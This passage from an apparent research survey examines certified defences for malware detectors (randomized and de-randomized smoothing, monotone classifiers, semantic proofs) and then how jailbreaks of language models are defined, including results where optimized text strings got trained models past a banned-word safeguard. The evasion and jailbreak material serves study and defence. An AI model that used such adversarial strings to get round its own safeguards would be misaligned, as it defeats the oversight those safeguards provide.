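Applying the method to whole machine instructions, found with a disassembler, gave a median radius of 137 instructions or other units, with 96.8% accuracy. An instruction often takes several bytes, so this certificate can cover longer edits, but only if the edits leave the division into instructions mostly unchanged.

Counting the files these certificates cover makes them sound much larger. A radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than $10^{606}$ files because there are so many ways to choose which bytes to edit and what to put there, but every one of those files is within 128 edits of the original. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), which lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the input, needs the same caution. On four language tasks, it increased the median number of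 inputs in the certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that could be about half a dozen extra edits. The paper did not test malware, whose files vary enormously in length. A variable rate might give long programs larger radii, but a radius of 1% of a program's length would still leave the network with roughly 69 bytes to classify.

### Which attacks fit inside the radius?

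Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks against MalConv with and without smoothing. They ran one of the attacks in both a white-box version, where the attacker can inspect the model, and a black-box version, where the attacker can only submit files and see scores. Distances in the table are medians over 500 attacked files from Sleipnir2, and the last two columns show attack success rates without smoothing and then with it.

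| Attack and what it changes | Edit distance | Success on Sleipnir2 | Success on VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField: header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| HDOS: an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Disp: moves code elsewhere (white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Disp (black-box) | 17.2 KB | 0.8% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% |
| Slack: unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
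| GAMMA: adds content from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

Four of the six attacks went well beyond the certifiable distance. Disp's median distance was about 125 times the median radius of 137 bytes, and GAMMA's was about 15,000 times. The two header attacks changed few enough bytes to fall within the radius, but they almost never succeeded even against the ordinary detector. The smoothed detector in these tests used a deletion rate of 97%, which limits the radius to 22 bytes under majority voting. That would not cover the 58 bytes changed by HDOS, although a certificate at a 99.5% deletion rate would.

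Small header edits can still evade detection. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack on the same part of the header fooled MalConv 49.5% of the time when the attacker could inspect the model. A certificate of about a hundred bytes therefore covers some attacks that would otherwise work, but only those that make the smallest edits.

Huang and colleagues defend the small radius by comparing it with YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns written by analysts. They ran a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample from VTFeed and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Editing those bytes would usually be enough to avoid the rule, so small edits can defeat a detector that people use. But someone attacking a neural network can make larger edits than those needed to evade YARA.

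Their other argument is that edit distance approximates the attacker's effort, because some attacks make one small edit at a time and check the result. This is reasonable for those attacks, but not for adding a megabyte of harmless content, which takes little more effort than adding a kilobyte. A packing tool, which compresses or encrypts a whole program so that it unpacks itself when run, can also change nearly every byte at once.

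Smoothing might also help against attacks that the proof doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues report that the smoothed detector matched or outperformed the ordinary one against four of the six attacks. The clearest benefit was against Disp, whose white-box success rate fell by 17 percentage points on one collection and 20 on the other. But Slack was more successful against the smoothed detector than the ordinary one on Sleipnir2, as was GAMMA on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two attacks add enough harmless-looking material to outweigh the malicious signal.

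The apparent improvement against GAMMA on Sleipnir2 also depends on the attacker targeting the smoothed detector directly. Those direct attacks succeeded 54.1% of the time, but 99.6% of the files GAMMA had prepared for the ordinary detector got past the smoothed one, so an attacker would use the second method. That method succeeded less than 3% of the time for Disp and Slack, so smoothing does seem to interfere with attacks tuned to the details of one network.

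### Certifying whole blocks

RS-Del allows edits anywhere in the file, but only within a tiny radius. Other researchers certify much larger changes by restricting where those changes can be. They cut the file into pieces, classify each piece separately and take a vote. This is called de-randomized smoothing, because there are few enough pieces to classify all of them instead of a random sample. The certificate therefore has no sampling error.

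Let each piece contain $w$ bytes. A block of $b$ altered bytes can overlap at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{b}{w} \right\rceil + 1$$

pieces, where the half-brackets now mean "round up". Each piece that changes its vote takes one from "malicious" and gives one to "harmless", which reduces the lead by two. If $n_m$ pieces vote malicious and $n_b$ vote harmless, and ties count as malicious, the decision is safe when

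$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta.$$

Saha and colleagues' system, DRSM, divides a two-megabyte input into 4 to 24 windows, each of which votes "malicious" or "harmless". With eight windows, a 250-kilobyte block can overlap two of them, so the winning label needs a lead of four votes to be certified. This version classified 97.79% of test files correctly but could certify only 40.85% against a block of that size. With 24 windows, accuracy fell to 90.24%, and the certified share was 53.97% for 80-kilobyte blocks and 2.03% for 880-kilobyte blocks. Short files probably account for part of the low figures, because DRSM ignores windows that contain only padding. A 500-kilobyte program therefore has at most two votes in the eight-window version and cannot get a lead of four.

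Saha and colleagues say their attacker can modify, append or insert bytes in one contiguous part of the file, but their proof doesn't cover insertion in the middle. It counts the windows that the attacker's block overlaps, which is correct if the block overwrites existing bytes or comes at the end. Bytes inserted in the middle shift everything after them and can change every later window. Saha and colleagues give this as a likely reason why an attack that extends the header still succeeded 72% of the time against four windows and 78% against eight.

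In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Gibert, Le and colleagues deal with this by padding a program's header and each of its sections with zeros until the length of each is a multiple of the chunk size. Content inserted between two sections then adds chunks without shifting the contents of existing ones. Added chunks bring new votes but remove few existing ones, so Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only $\Delta$ for insertions, compared with $2\Delta$ for overwriting. Their chunks are also much smaller, between 512 and 4,096 bytes.

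The experiments used programs of up to one megabyte. The MalConv version with 512-byte chunks classified 96.06% of unaltered test files correctly, compared with 96.96% for ordinary MalConv. The table shows the chunked version's certified accuracy against a single block.

| Size of the block relative to the file | Block overwrites existing bytes | Block is new content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
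| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These changes are far larger than the 0.06% that RS-Del typically certifies, and they include some that real attacks make. For overwriting, the certified set contains every file of the same length that differs from the original only within one block of the given size. For insertion, it contains the files made by inserting one block at the end of the file, between sections, in a new section or at the end of an existing section. The guarantee extends to several blocks if the defender adds up their values of $\Delta$.

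The condition for insertion seems to be one vote too lenient. Suppose a program has five chunks, the last of them partly empty, and is classified as malware by 4 votes to 1. An attacker adds 1,024 bytes to the end of the last section, starting in the empty space. Both $\Delta$ and the lead are 3, so the published condition holds. But if the addition changes the last chunk's vote from "malware" to "harmless" and the two new chunks also vote "harmless", the program is classified as harmless by 4 votes to 3. Requiring a lead of at least $\Delta + 1$ would fix this.

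Adding a section also requires changing the program's header, but the theorem covers only files that differ in the inserted content. These problems don't matter much for a file with hundreds of chunks and a large voting majority, but they could invalidate certificates for small programs or close votes.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when the changes are spread out. A 250-kilobyte file has 489 chunks of 512 bytes. If all vote "malicious", the formula allows $\Delta = 244$. An overwritten block of two bytes counts as two chunks because it might straddle a boundary, so the certificate covers 122 such blocks, or 244 bytes. For scattered changes, this is not much larger than RS-Del's 137 bytes. The chunk certificate's alignment step also doesn't protect against insertions in the middle of a section.

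Many changes that preserve function are scattered. Disp moves pieces of code from all over a program, and an attack called IPR replaces instructions throughout it with equivalent ones. Saha and colleagues tested both, although they place them outside their threat model. Disp succeeded 89.5% of the time against ordinary MalConv, 42% against DRSM with four windows, and 1% against DRSM with 20 or more. For IPR, the rate fell from 18% to 1%. Saha and colleagues suggest that scattered edits have less effect when each window has only one vote. They did not test an attacker who deliberately tries to change something in every window, which they describe as challenging but feasible.

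Adding a lot of harmless content is simpler. The certificates of Gibert and colleagues fail completely when the new content is as large as the original file, since it can then supply as many votes as the original. They acknowledge this and report that measured detection also drops sharply at that point. Malware that doubles in size still works. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GAMMA added a median of 2.10 megabytes, whereas the radius figures suggest a typical file of about 250 kilobytes. (Monotone classifiers, whose malware score can't fall when something is added, take a different approach to this problem.)

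Gibert and colleagues also tested several attacks that add a limited amount of content. Against a combination of these attacks, their MalConv detector caught 85.2% of the altered files, compared with 33% for ordinary MalConv and 66% for a version using RS-Del. The comparison with RS-Del may be unfair. They state that they deleted each byte with probability 3%, as in the original work, but Huang and colleagues used at least 90%, and 97% in their attack tests. Unless Gibert and colleagues meant that they kept each byte with probability 3%, they tested a much weaker version of RS-Del, and the formula would give it a certified radius of zero.

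### A radius in feature space

Detectors that use hand-designed features need a different kind of certificate. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) offers one for Windows malware. The method computes 2,381 features for each program and divides them into groups of about 50. During training, the main version sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. To classify a program, it makes 50 copies of the program's feature list and alters them following the same pattern. A set of decision trees labels each copy, and the program gets the majority label.

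From the votes they calculate $q$, a lower bound on the true share of copies that get the winning label, at 99.9% confidence. They then give the radius as

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious", $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $q$ is about 0.78, which gives $R \approx 0.23$. The certified set is supposed to contain every feature list within ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance $R$ of the original. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.3$, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.3.

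The formula comes from earlier work on images, where the proof requires independent noise on *every* number in the input. Giri and colleagues add noise to only a few of the features in each copy, so the guarantee does not follow. Suppose the trees rely on one feature whose value is just above the threshold where their answer changes. Most copies leave that feature untouched, so the vote can be nearly unanimous, but an arbitrarily small change to the feature can reverse the vote. Voting on copies with missing groups could support a different certificate, based on how many groups an attacker can alter, but Giri and colleagues do not derive one.

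Even if the guarantee held, it would probably cover very few real edits. The features include counts and sizes, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. Without it, adding one text string to a program could change a count by one, and adding one byte would change the file's size by one. Either change is more than three times the largest radius. Rescaling would bring more files within the radius, but someone would still have to work out which program edits, with all their side effects, stay within it.

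Giri and colleagues say their certificate protects against metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code while keeping its behaviour. They tested this with a public tool that rewrites programs in the same way. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so the rewriting was a weak attack on both. The detectors differed greatly only when the researchers also disturbed the feature lists directly. With 40% of the groups disturbed, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. However, the smoothed detector had trained on the same kind of disturbance, and some of the disturbed lists may not correspond to any program that runs.

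## Do defences built on program behaviour hold up better than defences that count edits?

The number of edits is a poor guide to which disguises work, because an attacker can add megabytes to a program without breaking it, while changing one byte can break it. A defender can instead start from the attacker's need to keep the malware working, and try to withstand every edit of a kind that does so, however large. This takes more effort than choosing a radius, because the defender has to work out which kinds of edit qualify. That effort would be unnecessary if detectors trained against abstract attacks, which take little computation, also resisted working malware. Two groups have tested whether they do.

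### Training against abstract changes

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) experimented with detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of these, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a document contains, where a path is the route from the document's root to an object such as a page or a script. A third, PDFRate, uses keyword counts and details such as the file's size and author. The researchers tested two versions of PDFRate, one with numerical features and one that reduces each feature to yes or no.

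Their abstract attacker changes the feature list directly. It starts from a malicious file's list $x_M$ and looks for a list $x$ that makes

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

as small as possible, where $f$ is the detector's score for maliciousness and $\lambda$ sets the price of changing features. Tong and colleagues added the resulting lists to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. They then attacked it with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that they still behave maliciously. The table shows how often EvadeML failed on 100 malicious test files.

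| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on abstract changes | The same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Abstract training was enough for PDFRate, but EvadeML could still evade SL2013 and Hidost on about a third of the files. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function, as with the path to a script that runs when the document opens. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087 and seven among Hidost's 961. The fourth column shows the results when they reran the abstract training without letting the attacker change those features.

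Over-coverage is a likely reason that the weaker training attack produced a stronger detector. An attacker who can change any feature can delete the path to the harmful script, and training still labels the result malicious, so the detector learns to flag feature lists with nothing malicious left in them. The extra rule also made the detectors more accurate on ordinary files, which fits this explanation. But the rule has to fix the right features, since Hidost resisted EvadeML 53% of the time when only the JavaScript features were fixed, which is worse than with no rule.

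Conserved features are hard to find by statistics. A standard method for selecting a few informative features also chose eight for SL2013, but only three of them were conserved. Many features common in malware, such as a missing author name, reflect its authors' laziness and are easy to change. The conserved features also detect malware poorly by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only these features missed 11% of ordinary malware at a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless files. An attack on a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction defeated a version of that detector that used only conserved features every time, while the version retrained with those features held constant still caught 98% of the files.

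The last column of the table is less impressive than it looks, because those detectors trained on the same attack that tested them. Against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose features to add, the robustness of the EvadeML-trained detectors was 0% in most cases. The detectors trained with conserved features fixed caught everything. (MalGAN produced only feature lists, but Tong and colleagues argue that someone could add the matching objects to a PDF.)

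Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same question in three fields. In each, they trained one copy of a model on examples from an unrealistic attack, which takes little computation but ignores real constraints, and another on examples from a realistic attack. They then tested both copies with the realistic attack. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one substitutes synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack keeps related measurements consistent with each other. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters actual files and runs them in a sandbox. The table shows the share of realistic attack examples that each model classified correctly.

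| Task | No special training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples did not help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by measuring where the examples lie. In the botnet data, the two attacks push examples in nearly the same direction, and both rely mostly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular port. In the malware data, the directions differ, and AIMED moves files much further, on average 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, compared with 0.02 times for the unrealistic attacks. The average of 42 may depend on a few extreme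 files, since the published standard deviations include one of 629 that seems to be in the wrong row.

Another weakness of the malware comparison is that the researchers generated the main set of unrealistic examples by attacking a neural network, because the actual detector was a random forest, which has no gradients to follow. That substitution doesn't explain the failure of MoEvA2, a trial-and-error attack whose examples satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down for the features. Training on those examples slightly reduced resistance to AIMED, from 76.3% to 75.8%. So satisfying a list of plausible constraints was not enough to make the abstract attack resemble the real one.

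Realistic examples are slow to generate. AIMED took about 45 seconds for each one, compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest abstract attack. Training on realistic examples also does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Removing part of a program is riskier for an attacker than adding to it, because the program may need the part. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, turned this asymmetry into a guarantee. Write $x \le x'$ if every number in the feature list $x'$ is at least as large as the matching number in $x$. A detector's score $f$ is monotone if

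$$x \le x' \quad \text{implies} \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

Suppose the detector flags every file that scores at least $\tau$, and it flags $x$. An attacker who only adds features produces some $x' \ge x$, and therefore

$$f(x') \ge f(x) \ge \tau.$$

The detector flags the altered file too. The size of the addition plays no part in the proof.

Suppose an ordinary detector gives an app 2 points for sending text messages in the background, −1 for containing a weather map and −1 for containing a game, and flags any app that scores 1 or more. Malware that only sends messages scores 2. If its author adds a map and a game, it scores 0 and passes. A monotone detector can't give negative points, so the map and the game get 0 points and the malware still scores 2. But a legitimate messaging app with a map and a game, which scored 0 on the ordinary detector, now scores 2 as well. The defender has to either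 accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss the malware.

An edit-distance certificate cannot be unlimited in this way. Enough insertions, deletions and substitutions can turn any file into any other, so a detector that withstood them all would have to give every file the same label. If attackers can add but not remove, they can turn a given file into only some others, and the detector can still label the rest differently.

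The proof applies only to features that attackers can raise but not lower, so Incer and colleagues had to build such features. They examined 13 categories of features from VirusTotal reports, which cover both a program's file and its behaviour in a sandbox, and kept eight in whole or in part. They dropped network addresses because attackers can change them at will. They kept digital signatures but reversed them, so that the feature is 1 if a given trusted company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can raise this feature by stripping a signature, but presumably can't lower it by obtaining one from Microsoft. They merged features in other categories. For example, switching packing tools would lower one feature and raise another, so they replaced the separate features with one for whether the program uses any packer.

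Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) later stated the argument in general form in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. The defender chooses a set $M$ of transformations the attacker can make. If no transformation in $M$ can lower any feature and the classifier is monotone, no sequence of those transformations can turn "malicious" into "harmless". They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier on some processed set of features. Such features always exist because a robust detector's own yes-or-no answer is a feature the attacker can't lower, but the theorem gives no way to find them without already having a robust detector.

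### What monotonicity costs

Incer and colleagues trained on VirusTotal scans from 2011 to 2014 and tested on programs scanned later. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware, and a monotone classifier caught 61.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It comes partly from the features they dropped and partly from the monotone rule, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

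They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either classified it as malware. One such pair caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and attackers cannot hide those files by adding to them. The other 17% remained open to evasion. Using both detectors is sensible for a defender because attackers who don't disguise their malware still face the better detector.

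Forcing a classifier to be monotone does no good if adding content to a file can lower its feature values. The standard EMBER features include the proportion of each byte value in a file. If 20 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value and an attacker adds 100 bytes with other values, the proportion falls from 20% to 10%, although all the original bytes are still there. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight published attacks against 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. With EMBER features, monotone decision trees withstood all the attacks on 73.5% of the files, and unconstrained trees did so on 75.0%.

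They then chose 40 features that are difficult to lower without the source code. The monotone trees using these features withstood every attack but separated malware from harmless software badly. The chance that a random malicious file scored higher than a random harmless one was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for unconstrained trees using the same features. The unconstrained trees still withstood 99.0% of attacks, so a defender might prefer them. However, each attack was limited to one minute and could not inspect the model. No attacker limited to the assumed transformations could do better against the monotone trees, but one with more time or access to the model would probably do better against the unconstrained trees.

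The newest design reduces the cost. MalSets, an Android detector from Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, begins with the set $S$ of text strings that describe an app, such as its permissions and the functions it calls. A neural network converts each string $s$ into 200 non-negative signals $\phi_j(s)$. For each signal the detector keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app, and then adds these up with weights $w_j$ that cannot be negative:

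$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s).$$

Adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it. Only the final sum has to be monotone, so the network that processes the strings can learn complicated patterns. It can also process strings that first appeared after training, whereas the usual fixed list of 10,000 features captures a median of only 28% of an app's strings.

Herzog and colleagues tested this on Google Play apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 100 for a perfect detector.

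| Type of detector | F1 without the monotone rule | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

All these scores are low, but MalSets does better than most earlier unprotected detectors, partly because it uses more information from each app. If a harmless app has every visible feature of some malicious app, a monotone detector must score the harmless one at least as high. This affected 32% of malware when the detector used the fixed list and 3% when it used all the strings.

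An attack based on the code of Pierazzi and colleagues, which transplants pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the earlier non-monotone detectors. It never succeeded against the monotone detectors, as the proof guarantees for attacks that only add to an app. The high success rates against the other detectors may be exaggerated, because Herzog and colleagues calculated how up to 100 transplants would change each app's feature list without building the modified apps.

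They also simulated an attacker who disguises every malicious app from the start, while the defender keeps retraining on some of the disguised apps. Without the monotone rule, MalSets scored 36.7 if the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed, and 30.3 if the attacker continued until the app looked safe enough to escape an analyst's attention. With the rule, it scored 38.4 in both cases. The rule raised the score by 1.7 points against the first attacker and 8.1 against the second, but lowers it by almost ten points if nobody attacks.

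### Removal and concealment

Microsoft wrote that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade these models. In the messaging example, the malware passes if its author finds a way to send messages that the detector doesn't record. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation outside their threat model but accept that both are feasible, citing an attack by Scano and colleagues. Incer and colleagues argue only that removing an imported function or a file operation is "not trivial", since the malware probably needs it. Malware authors have their own source code, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an import requires it and that people who rent malware may not have it.

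Recording what a program does when it runs counters some kinds of concealment, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes monotone classifiers for execution logs, where each new line can only raise the estimated chance that a program is malicious, so padding the log with innocent activity can't lower the score. But malware that recognises a sandbox and stays idle produces a shorter log and a lower score. Staying idle amounts to removing features from the input of a monotone detector that relies on sandbox reports, and it requires no change to the harmful code.

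### Certifying parts of a PDF

Some attacks on PDF detectors delete content. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to withstand both insertions and deletions, within limits based on the document's structure. The objects in a PDF form a tree, and they measured distance by the number of branches directly below the root that an attacker had altered. At a distance of one, the attacker may insert anything into one branch, or delete part or all of one branch.

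The branch for pages alone accounts for 1,195 of the yes-or-no features, so the certified set for insertions there includes up to $2^{1195}$ feature lists. This set covers inserting any number of pages from any number of harmless documents. Most of these lists probably don't match any real PDF.

No computer could check so many lists one at a time, so the proof uses intervals. Suppose a file's score is $3a - b - c$, the file has $a = 1$, and the attacker can set $b$ and $c$ to 0 or 1. The score must then lie between 1 and 3, so if the threshold is 0, the file is safe because the attacker can't move its score across the threshold. For a neural network, the method calculates an interval for every unit in one layer and uses these to calculate the intervals in the next. The calculated intervals can be wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to certify a safe file, but it won't certify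 an unsafe one. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve the worst score in the interval.

The resulting detector classified 99.74% of ordinary test files correctly. On average over three such properties, 92.27% of the malicious files had a certificate. The detector wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files. That is low compared with the 85% in an earlier attempt to train a PDF detector on attacks, but more than five times the rate of the best detectors without protection. Certified deletions may contribute to the false alarms, because if the attacker's script sits in a single branch, the certified set includes the document without the script, and the detector must classify that document as malicious too.

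Chen and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who ignored the limits. One improved version of EvadeML needed up to 21 times as many changes to evade the certified detector as to evade the others. When they adapted the attack to the certified properties, the figure fell to 3.7. The certificate seems to have blocked the easiest evasions but not those that take more changes. A certificate around known malicious files covers little of what an attacker can build by inserting malicious code into a harmless PDF. The certificate helped least against that attack, where the detector did only 2% better than the strongest alternative.

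### Proofs about what a program does

Monotone and branch-based guarantees still depend on features, which only partly reflect what a program does. In 2008, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, developed a way to prove things about detectors that look for disguised versions of known malware. Let $O$ be an obfuscation, a transformation that makes a program harder to understand but preserves its function. Write $M \hookrightarrow P$ if program $P$ is infected with malware $M$, and $D(P,M)=1$ if the detector reports that infection. The detector is complete for $O$ if, for every $M$,

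$$O(M) \hookrightarrow P \quad \text{implies} \quad D(P,M) = 1.$$

In other words, it never misses malware disguised by $O$. It is sound for $O$ if the converse holds, so that it never raises a false alarm. Both properties matter, because a detector that flags every program is complete for every obfuscation but raises false alarms.

Their proofs have two steps. The first shows that the detector gives the same answers as an idealised one that compares execution traces, which are records of what programs do as they run. The second checks whether the idealised detector ignores the changes that the obfuscation makes to a trace. Suppose a piece of malware performs actions $a, b, c$, and an obfuscation inserts steps $n$ that have no effect, giving $a, n, b, n, n, c$. A detector that drops steps without effect before comparing traces is left with $a, b, c$ in both cases, however many such steps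 the obfuscation inserts.

Dalla Preda and colleagues used this method to show that ordinary signature matching is generally sound but not complete. They also proved that the detector in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005), which takes the meaning of instructions into account, is complete for several common obfuscations. A third detector, based on model checking (an automated way of testing whether a program can behave in a specified way), was complete for only some of these.

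The proofs assume that the detector's supporting tools are perfect. For example, a detector may need a map of the paths execution can take through a program, and real tools sometimes get that map wrong. When they do, a proof that the idealised detector misses something still applies to the real one, but a proof that it misses nothing does not. Even with perfect tools, every detector can be defeated by some obfuscation, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is malicious. The definitions also start from a known $M$, so their guarantees don't cover new malware.

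### Rules and radii compared

The guarantees in this section cover every change allowed by a rule about what the attacker may do, so the certified set can be enormous or infinite. This clearly improves on counting edits for the attacks that add the most content. GAMMA adds far more harmless content than any RS-Del radius covers, but that content wouldn't help malware evade a monotone detector, provided that additions can't lower the detector's feature values.

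But neither kind of certified set contains the other. RS-Del covers the removal of any hundred or so bytes from a typical file, including the bytes that name an imported function. Removing that function may be enough to get past a monotone detector. The monotone rule still helps after a removal, because anything the attacker then adds cannot lower the score further.

Monotone detectors also partly address the objection that real attackers need not start from a known malicious file. If a monotone detector flags a standalone payload, it must also flag every program whose features include all the payload's features, whether the attacker began with the payload or with a popular game. This works only if the detector records those features wherever they occur. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, some malicious PDFs built from harmless ones got past detectors because their scripts sat on unusual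 paths that the feature list left out.

Someone also has to decide what the rule allows, and the proof can't show that the decision is right. Incer and colleagues judged for themselves, one category at a time, what a malware author could easily change. Such judgements can go out of date when a new tool automates a change that used to need the source code, so Gimenez and colleagues make their certificate conditional on someone keeping the analysis of attackers' abilities current.

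## Is preserving intent the right way to define a jailbreak?

Everyone agrees that malware must still do its damage, which gives defences based on program behaviour a clear starting point, but researchers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Some require a jailbreak to serve the intent of a plain harmful request, while others count any prompt that produces harmful output. The definition determines which prompts a certified set would have to contain.

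### Comparing the response with the original request

A review of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *SoK*, starts from a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that a model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to get a jailbreak prompt $P_j$, and the model gives a response $R$:

$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j).$$

The jailbreak succeeds if

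$$\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true},$$

which means that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. This is a relational definition, because success depends on how the response relates to an earlier request.

The judge never sees $P_j$. Xu and colleagues leave it out because the transformation may change the wording so much that the intent becomes hard to match. As a result, nothing in the definition requires the jailbreak prompt itself to preserve the intent. $T$ can be any function from prompts to prompts, and for any two prompts some function turns the first into the second. The condition $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$ therefore excludes nothing, and the successful jailbreaks for a given request are simply

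$$J(P_{\text{harm}}) = \{\,p : \mathrm{Judge}(M(p), P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}\,\}.$$

A request for a poem belongs to this set if the model happens to answer it with the forbidden instructions.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. Its written definition of a jailbreak is a malicious input rewritten "with the same intent", but its formula checks only the response against the original request.

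*DARWIN* (2026) constrains $T$ directly by using a language model as a judge, which compares the harmful goal with the disguised prompt and decides whether the prompt still asks for the same help. The prompt may use new wording, another language or a fictional setting, but it fails if it only shares the topic or asks how to prevent the harm. The judge must not use the original goal to fill in what the disguised prompt leaves out, and doubtful cases count as failures.

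Requiring a jailbreak to preserve intent resembles requiring altered malware to still work, but it may exclude some of the best disguises. If a careful reader can't recover a prompt's purpose, a guardrail may miss it too, and the attacker may still get what they wanted.

There are good reasons to check both the prompt and the response. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) points out that disguising a request can corrupt its meaning and that the model can then make things up, so the answer may differ from what the attacker wanted. Some responses that aren't refusals still have nothing to do with the attacker's goal.

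### Counting any harmful output

An outcome definition needs no original request. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the set of unsafe outputs, which stays the same whatever the user typed. An attack succeeds if it finds any prompt $x$ with

$$M(x) \in \mathcal{D}^*.$$

The outcome and relational definitions are closely related. Suppose $\mathcal{D}^*$ contains exactly the responses that would fulfil at least one harmful request. Then the union of the sets $J(P_{\text{harm}})$ over all harmful requests contains the same prompts that the outcome definition picks out, if we ignore the condition that the model would normally refuse the plain request. The relational definition also specifies which request each response fulfils, so a harmful response unrelated to the request under test counts as a success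 only under the outcome definition.

Researchers can switch from one definition to the other without noticing. When Xu and colleagues define attack success rate, they give the judge $P_j$ instead of $P_{\text{harm}}$ and count a success if the model violates its safety policy. This may be only a mistake in notation, but the definition as written describes a different test.

To test defences without arguing about what counts as harm, Kim and colleagues defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word, and with the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question. When an attacker added an optimized string of text to the questions, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on such strings worked until the attacker optimized new ones, after which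 the models avoided the word between 0% and 8.7% of the time.

A filter that searches each output for "purple" solves this problem for every possible prompt. With an exact definition of harmful output, a defender could have a guarantee without choosing any perturbation set.

Real harm has no exact definition. Kim and colleagues write $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the definition that a defender uses, and an attacker can aim for outputs that are in $\mathcal{D}^*$ but not in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. Even their toy problem shows how such a gap might arise. When asked what red and blue make, one of the trained models described a colour between the two. This answer passes the filter, but it would reveal the secret if the secret were the colour itself.

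### Does an attacker's prompt have any natural limit?

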